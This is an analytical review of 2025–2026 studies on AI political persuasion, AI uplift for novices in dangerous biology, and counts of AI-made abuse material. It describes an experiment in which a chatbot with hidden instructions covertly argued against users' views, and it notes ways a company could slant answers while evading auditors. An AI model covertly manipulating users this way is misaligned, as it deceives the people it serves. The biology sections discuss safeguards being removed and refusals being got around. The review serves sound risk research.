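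Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign ads in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In August 2025, they asked participants whether undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Conversations with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. When the issue was a $15 minimum wage, chatbots arguing against the increase shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 points for the ad. The 5.9-point figure is less reliable because a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the ad. The researchers had to use the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two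 groups of participants.

In November 2025, the researchers tested a newer set of models without an ad for comparison. The average shifts ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked for opinions only right after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of these shifts lasted.

Expressing an opinion in a survey commits a person to nothing, so *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. To sign, a person had to open another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and the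 researchers counted only those who finished. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral subject such as recycling. The persuasive conversations also raised donations to the organizations, but only by about 8 pence per person.

The researchers recorded the signatures minutes after the conversation. The timing hardly matters for a petition, because a signature still counts even if the effect later fades. But voters usually cast their ballots days or weeks after hearing an argument, and by then the effect may have faded.

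Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the chatbots that changed the most minds collected the most signatures. This evidence is weak because all eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, leaving little variation in signing to correlate with opinion change. Better evidence is that opinions shifted mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. A campaign might therefore gain more from a chatbot that gets its own supporters to vote than from one that argues with opponents. A trial that measures only opinions would not detect this effect.

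These effects may also shrink as chatbots become a partisan subject. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them first read that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of its politicians. People who read this warning wrote more and argued back. The warning cut persuasion by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

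### Receiving a message and accepting it

Most of these trials test only the second step of the receive-and-accept chain, which Chen and colleagues take from a 1992 book by the political scientist John Zaller. With both steps included, the average effect on a population is

share of people reached × average effect on the people reached.

Experiments that force exposure reach 100% of their participants. If a conversation moves people by 20 points but only 1% of the country has it, national opinion moves by 0.2 points. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, criticizes researchers for concentrating on persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suspect that the main obstacle to getting people to act is getting them into the conversation at all.

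The two factors can also offset each other. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are the easiest to reach, but Velez and colleagues note that they are probably the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Multiplying the number of people who would talk to a political chatbot by an effect from a paid survey could therefore overstate the total effect on opinion.

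Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They first measured how well each method persuades people who receive the message. In a trial with 5,198 participants, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 points, and so did a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students. Five weeks later, about 5 points remained in both cases. In a second trial, with 5,267 people, three policies and campaign ads of normal length, they again found no advantage for the chatbot. The models that beat ads in the 2026 comparison were newer than those in these trials.

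They then worked out what it would cost to reach people. For ads, they took the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks and assumed only 1% of it would occur outside a survey. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one person would cost $100.

Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If the effect is 5 percentage points, one conversation in 20 changes someone's mind, so each persuaded person costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost, as did recruiting on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

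| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per person persuaded | Estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 people persuaded in a month |
| Meta ad for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | no estimate |
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 people persuaded |
| Paid chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 people persuaded |

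The people in the last two columns are those who would tell a survey a month later that they supported a policy they would otherwise not have supported. Chen and colleagues call them votes, although nobody in the study cast a vote.

The estimate of 57,000 is based on a very low response rate. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, 73, or less than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million people, about half of all American adults, saw the ad and responded at the same rate, around 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 would change their minds. A presidential campaign could easily afford this, since it would cost roughly $4 million at the trial's prices, so the obstacle is the low response rate.

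Chen and colleagues conclude that ads are much easier to scale up, but their figures make this less obvious. The chatbot campaign would persuade about one in 2,300 people who saw the invitation, close to the one in 2,000 they assume for the ads. But campaigns can show the same voter an ad many times and on many channels, and it is not clear that a second invitation to a chatbot would attract many people who ignored the first.

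The comparison also depends heavily on how much the effects shrink outside a survey. The 1% figure for ads was the lowest guess from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues consulted. The median guess would lower the cost of persuading someone by ad to about $7. Chen and colleagues assumed no shrinkage for the chatbot. If only 1% of its effect remained, as they assumed for ads, its cost would rise to between $4,800 and $7,400 per person.

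The chatbot's effect should be discounted less than the video ad's, because somebody who chooses to write to a chatbot is paying attention, whereas somebody waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But it should still shrink somewhat, since Chen and colleagues saw from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific. A university also ran the Meta ads, and people may trust its invitation more than a political party's. On balance, the published prices probably make chatbots look more cost-effective than they are.

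### How often people raise politics with a chatbot

A company that owns a popular chatbot could slant its answers when users ask political questions, without having to pay for their attention. How much influence this would give the company depends partly on how often users ask such questions.

For most of the year, people rarely ask chatbots about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week about six weeks before the election. Around 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the broadest sense, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, involved someone asking whom or what to vote for.

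Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. People mostly wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Voters in those contests have little else to go on, so a slanted answer could influence them more than it would in a Senate race.

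These figures come from one company, about its own product, and Claude's users are not a cross-section of voters. The company also counted conversations rather than people. Somebody who has 20 conversations a week may well discuss an election at some point in the autumn even if only one conversation in 200 is about elections. A fairly high share of users can therefore discuss elections even when a low share of conversations are about them.

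Campaigns can start the conversation themselves, but people may object to being contacted by a chatbot. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described various kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. In both countries, people rated contact from an AI chatbot as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact from a human campaigner, and it lowered their trust in the organization behind it. They also rated openly persuasive contact worse than contact that only offered information. However, the researchers report no comparable drop in willingness to take part when the contact came from AI, so people may disapprove of a political chatbot and still talk to it.

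Velez and colleagues cite Felix Simon's essay *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Transformer, September 2026) for the view that chatbots may have few chances to persuade people in everyday use. Two months after the essay appeared, they published an experiment that measured how scarce those chances are.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiment by Velez and colleagues addresses the worry that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change what millions of people think. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Many people noticed, and the experiment tested what a subtler attempt would achieve.

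They built their own chatbot service, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them for four weeks to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

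- The stealth group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so in passing, at most once in a conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions.
- The single-conversation group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view of UBI.

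All three groups earned money for having at least ten conversations a week on any topic. In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI, had a short chat, and answered the questions again. This chat was the persuasive conversation for the single-conversation group, while the other groups chatted about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. One overt conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On the survey's five-point scale, the covert effect was 0.05 points, which Velez and colleagues compare to the effect of a campaign ad on how people rate a candidate. When they treated a question about a universal basic income of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical referendum, covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage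 point and the overt conversation shifted it by 21.

The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention UBI at least once to nearly everyone in the stealth group. After five weeks, it had done so for only a third. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggestions for economic topics on the home page. Exposure almost doubled, but by the end 40% of the group had still never seen the message. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations.

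Most other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to persuade. The researchers chose UBI partly because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and the effects of AI. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot told to change minds about abortion would hardly ever have had a chance to try.

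Weak models do not seem to explain the small effect. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation with the same models moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 SD (DeepSeek) and 0.82 SD (Claude). Covert persuasion can also evidently work when researchers make sure that the conversation takes place. Before the main experiment, they tested a similar set of hidden instructions by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it more positively to some of them than it otherwise would have. That moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the UBI effect in the main experiment, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

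### Why the gap was tenfold

The results make it possible to divide the tenfold gap between Zaller's two steps. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The figure is lower than 60% probably because some mentions of UBI did not argue for the intended side.) If the hidden instructions had no effect on anyone else, the whole average shift of 0.034 SD must have come from that 51%. Their own average shift was then

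0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD,

or 0.068 SD before rounding. This is twice the effect on the whole group, but the overt conversation's 0.36 SD is still about five times larger. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about 2, and weaker persuasion of the people reached for a factor of about 5.

The covert campaign's effect was small partly because the message did not reach every participant. If it had reached all of them and worked equally well on each, the effect would have risen from 0.034 to 0.068 SD, which is still small.

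The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions did not cause anybody to have fewer persuasive conversations, which is easy to believe. It also assumes that the instructions changed opinions only through those conversations. This is less certain, because the instructions might also have slanted the chatbot's answers about jobs or welfare without any argument about UBI. Some of the 0.034 SD would then have come from people counted as unreached, and the effect on those counted as reached would be smaller than 0.068 SD. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than either assumption. The confidence interval for the 0.068 SD runs from zero to 0.136, so the factor of 5 could be less than 3 or far more than 5.

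The factor of 5 also combines several causes. One is length. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, against 212 in the overt chat. Another is that the stealth messages reached only people who talked about economics, who may have had firmer views, while the overt conversation reached everyone in its group, whatever they usually talked about.

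A third cause is timing. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, but people in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for UBI in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Among people with an opening in the final week, it was 0.087 SD. Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting these figures as causal, since people chose when to talk about economics, but the figures are consistent with an effect that fades quickly.

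The effect of the overt UBI conversation would also have faded. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, and in the social media test three-fifths lasted three weeks. If the UBI effect had faded at similar rates, between 0.12 and 0.22 SD would have remained, roughly four to six times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. For an election, this is a fairer comparison than the tenfold gap.

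Giving the chatbot more chances to bring up UBI did not visibly make it more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many chances it would get. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The researchers suggest that a brief aside is a weak form of persuasion, in which case a few more asides would not help much.

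That is plausible, but the test was not very demanding. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one extra conversation would add only about 0.03 SD, too little for this comparison to detect reliably. The weekly surveys have the same weakness. They show no growing effect over the eight weeks, but most of the stealth group had heard nothing about UBI until the last three weeks.

### What a more determined company could do

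Velez and colleagues give reasons to think the true danger is smaller than they estimated. People have weaker opinions about UBI than about most political issues, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas like it. Voters should be harder to move on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. Participants also earned money for using the chatbot, and the researchers redesigned the service halfway through to get them talking about economics.

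Other limits mean the experiment may understate the effect. The researchers kept the instructions mild so that users would not become suspicious. A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder or more often, train the model to be more persuasive, or steer its web searches towards biased sources. Participants had known the chatbot for only four weeks before the experiment began, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. They also knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive information. Because the researchers measured only opinions, the experiment cannot rule out an effect on actions like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who already agreed.

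Arguing harder would make the campaign easier to notice. Even with the mild version, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it. The overt chat raised the rating for trying to persuade by 1.55 SD compared with the chat about autumn, against 0.13 SD for the covert version. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly sending its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political. Slanting answers on many subjects at once would give the company more chances to persuade, but it would also make the slant easier for auditors to catch.

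The best argument for taking the small effect seriously is that some elections are very close, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. In a two-way race, moving 1% of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 2 points. But the 1-point shift is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and it concerns an imaginary referendum on a policy few people feel strongly about. It also applies only to people who use the chatbot. If a third of voters used it and the shift among them was 1 point, the margin would change by about two-thirds of a point, provided nobody exposed the scheme before the vote.

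## Whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

A novice who gets most of the way to making a virus still has no virus, whereas a political campaign gains from every voter it persuades. Studies of biological misuse therefore need to measure whether novices finish, as well as whether AI helps them make progress. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI got somewhat further than novices with only the internet, but no more of them finished. When novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer, AI more than tripled their accuracy.

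### How an uplift study works

Uplift studies let the comparison group search the web because would-be attackers could do that before chatbots existed. A chatbot that reproduces a textbook page adds nothing for someone who could have found the page with a search engine. If the comparison group had to work from memory, any source of information, such as a public library, would look dangerous.

Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so keeping AI away from the comparison group takes some effort. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked those answers and every chatbot they knew of. They also stopped participants from asking other people for help by email or on forums. AI would add less than the trial suggests for a real novice who has a knowledgeable friend, though somebody planning an attack would have good reason not to ask one.

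Researchers also have to decide whether to turn off a model's safeguards, which lets them measure how much the model could help someone who had evaded them. If the safeguards stay on, a small effect could mean either that the model couldn't help much or that it refused to answer.

The choice of task matters most. A written plan is easy to collect and grade, but it may contain a mistake that becomes apparent only when someone tries to carry out the plan.

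The first studies used written plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), published by the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people with varying expertise plan an attack with or without a chatbot. Compared with the group without a chatbot, people using one chatbot scored slightly lower and people using another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbots were public versions that refused some requests. OpenAI avoided that problem in its 2024 study of 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students by giving the participants with AI a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. AI raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students on a ten-point scale, but neither increase was statistically significant.

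### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a random sample of the public.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including ones released during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

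Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. After a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, they had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

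The main outcome was success at cell culture, cloning and virus production, together called the core sequence. Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks, as did five in the comparison group. Completing them did not require making a virus from scratch, because the laboratory was already equipped and nobody had to carry the product of one task through to the next. Both completion rates therefore probably overstate what novices could do on their own.

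| Outcome | With AI | Web only | Risk ratio (range) | Status of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Planned, main outcome |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Planned, secondary outcome |
| Progress through 22 steps | Ahead at 21 | – | – | Exploratory |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | Added afterwards |
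| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Added afterwards |

The best sign that AI helped was in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a lead at least as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Leaving out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions widens the lead to 79.7% against 62.5%, enough to meet the cutoff. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

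This is decent evidence, but the researchers tested four tasks separately. Even if AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would produce at least one result past the 5% cutoff up to 19% of the time. People who attend nearly every session may also differ from those who don't, so excluding people who miss more can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into smaller steps and recorded how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group led at 21 of the 22 steps, but those leads are far from independent evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at later steps. Active Site, which ran the trial, counts 16 steps out of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, presumably because it divides the work differently. Either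 way, AI users started more of the tasks and tended to get further. In a statistical model of their progress, the probability of a real benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The pooled estimates came from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing how few people had completed the harder tasks. It combines all five tasks and uses the results on each to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task, the best guess is that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with roughly an 86% probability that it helps at all. In the product model, gains of that size on three tasks in a row would multiply the chance of completing all three by nearly 3. The same analysis puts the gain for the core sequence at only 1.32, so there is no sign of such compounding. The researchers had good reason to pool the data, but they didn't choose the method in advance, and the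 uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect.

AI also helped most with cell culture, which was not the bottleneck. More than half of the novices without AI mastered that step, so even if AI had got every participant through it, the 1/p limit implies that overall completion could have risen by a factor of at most 1.8. With everything else unchanged, the actual improvement in cell culture would have added roughly one finisher. The bottlenecks were cloning and virus production. AI made no detectable difference to the success rate in either, though the trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit.

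### Novices at a computer

The results look very different without a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Most of the sets were multiple-choice questions, and two involved longer problems that required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the AI group could consult several mid-2025 models and compare their answers.

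Accuracy rose from about 5% with the web to just over 17% with AI, a ratio of about 3.4. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Expert virologists working without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

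The sample is a bigger weakness. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. This controls for differences in their ability, but ten people may not represent novices in general. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Some participants in both groups had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

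The exception among the eight is a long virology task, on which novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the scientific paper with the key information reduced AI's advantage, since finding the right paper is much of what a novice needs help with. This explanation is reasonable, but some models also refused to answer on this task, and the researchers accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the version participants received.

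Zhang and colleagues report that, with safeguards on, 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is better evidence that safeguards let through a lot of advanced biology than that they fail against attackers. The paper infers that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, but users who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, and a model may answer an exam-style biology question while refusing an open request for help with a weapon.

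### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

The two studies tested models from the same period, so the difference can't be due to progress in AI. People had expected a large effect in the laboratory too, because of how well models did on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary by one of the laboratory trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The AI group in the laboratory had o3 from the first day.

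One popular explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and doing and can't easily write down, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, as you would expect if watching the work matters more than reading about it. The AI group could choose among several models, which may have split their votes, but they consulted AI more often than any one website and still preferred the videos.

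Yet tacit knowledge does not explain the results very well. Cell culture was supposed to depend heavily on it, but novices did much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, and AI helped most with that task. AI users did no better at finishing the cloning task, even though it involves more analysis of written DNA sequences, which seems well suited to a language model.

Cloning went wrong mostly because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the comparison group, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate. A trained biologist might have caught these errors, but a novice may not know enough to doubt a confident answer or think of the right follow-up question.

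Benchmark scores measure what a model can do for someone who already knows how to ask, because experts write the questions. The model gets a clear problem in the proper technical vocabulary, with all the relevant details. A novice whose cells are dying in the laboratory has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them to the chatbot. Benchmarks don't test whether novices can do this.

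Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation, because novices using AI scored well below the AI alone on tests that involved no laboratory work. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Tacit knowledge of laboratory work can't explain either gap, so some of the difference must come from how people question the AI or how they decide which answers to accept.

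Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better on these tests. Deferring makes sense when the model answers more accurately than they would and a wrong answer loses one mark. In a laboratory, trusting a wrong answer can waste days of work, and novices can't reliably tell when to trust the AI, so training them to defer might not close the gap.

Using AI more did not seem to help either. Laboratory participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, but those who used it most were not detectably more successful at cell culture, the only task on which enough people succeeded to check. Uploading more images for the models to examine also made no detectable difference. Both comparisons are imprecise and could be misleading, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. Four people in ten never uploaded an image. METR suggests that people may be slow to learn how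 to use these tools well, in which case the trial understates what practised users could do.

Between the second and eighth weeks, members of the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while members of the comparison group became more convinced that it would have helped them. People without a tool are evidently poor judges of how much it would help them.

### What developers concluded in 2026

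Anthropic has reported uplift trials more often than most developers. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, lists one by Anthropic and none by the others. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or the same resources and Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that notable uplift in such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

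Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the company's two current thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic treated its strongest models of mid-2026 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with varying confidence. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled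 out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, which limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

Treating a model as CB-1 can be consistent with the laboratory trial, in which AI did not detectably help novices finish. The trial tested models about a year older, and someone with a basic technical background has a head start on most of its participants. The CB-1 designation is also a precaution that a company can reasonably take before anyone has measured the danger in a laboratory. METR recommends developing safeguards in advance because they take months to build.

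The best evidence on newer models comes from experts writing plans. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had specialists work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was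 good at reviewing literature and computation, but it often overrated the novelty of minor changes or cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

These figures suggest that AI saves experts a great deal of time in producing plans that probably wouldn't work. Even the time saved is uncertain, because the participants and graders had to guess how the work would have gone without AI. In the laboratory trial, the comparison group had to guess how the work would have gone with AI, and it grew more confident in AI while the people using AI grew less confident. Comparing the experts with a group of specialists working without the model would have provided much better evidence.

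Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this method will predict a sudden jump in ability. Those are fair criticisms. If each new model does only slightly better than the last, a company without a fixed threshold can always conclude that the latest one isn't dangerous enough to count.

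No laboratory trial as large as Hong and colleagues' appears to have tested 2026 models, or novices with long practice in using AI. For now, most of the public evidence about current models comes from these expert exercises and the automated tests that accompany them, and neither involves anyone doing the laboratory work by hand.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

An attack needs only one success, so the average novice is probably not the person to worry about. Whoever attempts one is likely to be more determined than a student paid by the hour, and may be better trained or belong to a well-funded group. Experts can also catch a model's mistakes and already know how to handle the equipment. If AI makes experts dangerous before novices, a study that finds no effect among novices could miss the risk.

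Some evidence supports this view. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more than the students, although neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's explanation of its safeguards for the Fable 5 model cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active offensive programs, which the company says AI could accelerate. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). State-backed research groups were among those it caught, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). These disclosures describe who used the model but do not establish that it made any of them more capable.

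But novices were central to Amodei's 2023 warning, because the missing steps he expected AI to fill in matter most to people who could not work them out themselves. Novices also far outnumber virologists, so even a small increase in each one's chance of success could matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues could check the claim directly by testing novices with the safety classifiers off, about two years after he made it.

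The 1/p limit also means that experts have less to gain at the steps they can already do, but this applies only to familiar techniques. When the aim is a weapon that nobody has made before, even an expert may have only a tiny chance of succeeding at some steps, which leaves far more room for AI to help. The CB-2 threshold is meant to cover that situation, and a trial of novices provides almost no evidence about it.

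AI may also help some kinds of novice much more than others. Hong and colleagues looked for this in cell culture and found no clear difference by reasoning ability, prior biology experience or prior experience with AI. But all their participants were beginners, and only 77 had AI, which is too few to show what the most gifted novice in a thousand could do with it.

The trial also supplied a baseline, which is useful whoever the eventual attacker is. METR notes that before the trial, people disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. Researchers now know that around 7% of such a group can complete these tasks with the web, so they can better judge how worrying a later increase would be. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat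 would come with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that other things besides novices' lack of skill were holding attacks back.

I think the objection is a good reason to run a different trial next, but not to dismiss this one. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though it acknowledges they will be much harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define in new research, and the work could be dangerous and needs closer oversight. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

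## Predicted harms that did grow large

Election deepfakes, covert persuasion by chatbots and AI help for novices in a laboratory have all had small measured effects so far. But some other uses of AI that people warned about have done serious damage. In a 2019 paper, for example, Chesney and Citron warned about deepfakes in sex videos as well as in elections. There are now counts from 2025 or 2026 for sexual deepfakes, fraud and computer intrusion. These counts cover harm that people found or reported. None comes from a trial, so they don't show how much would have happened without AI.

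### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The most detailed counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a reporting hotline. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity began monitoring such material in early 2023 and that its analysts judged 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 to show realistic abuse. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

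The overall rise was only 14%, but the material shifted from still images towards video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up 26,362% from the 13 or so that analysts found the year before. The percentage is so large because the starting number was tiny, but an increase to thousands of videos is still a real change, and many of them show real, recognisable children. If the totals for the two years are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. That fall could reflect where analysts happened to look as much as what offenders made.

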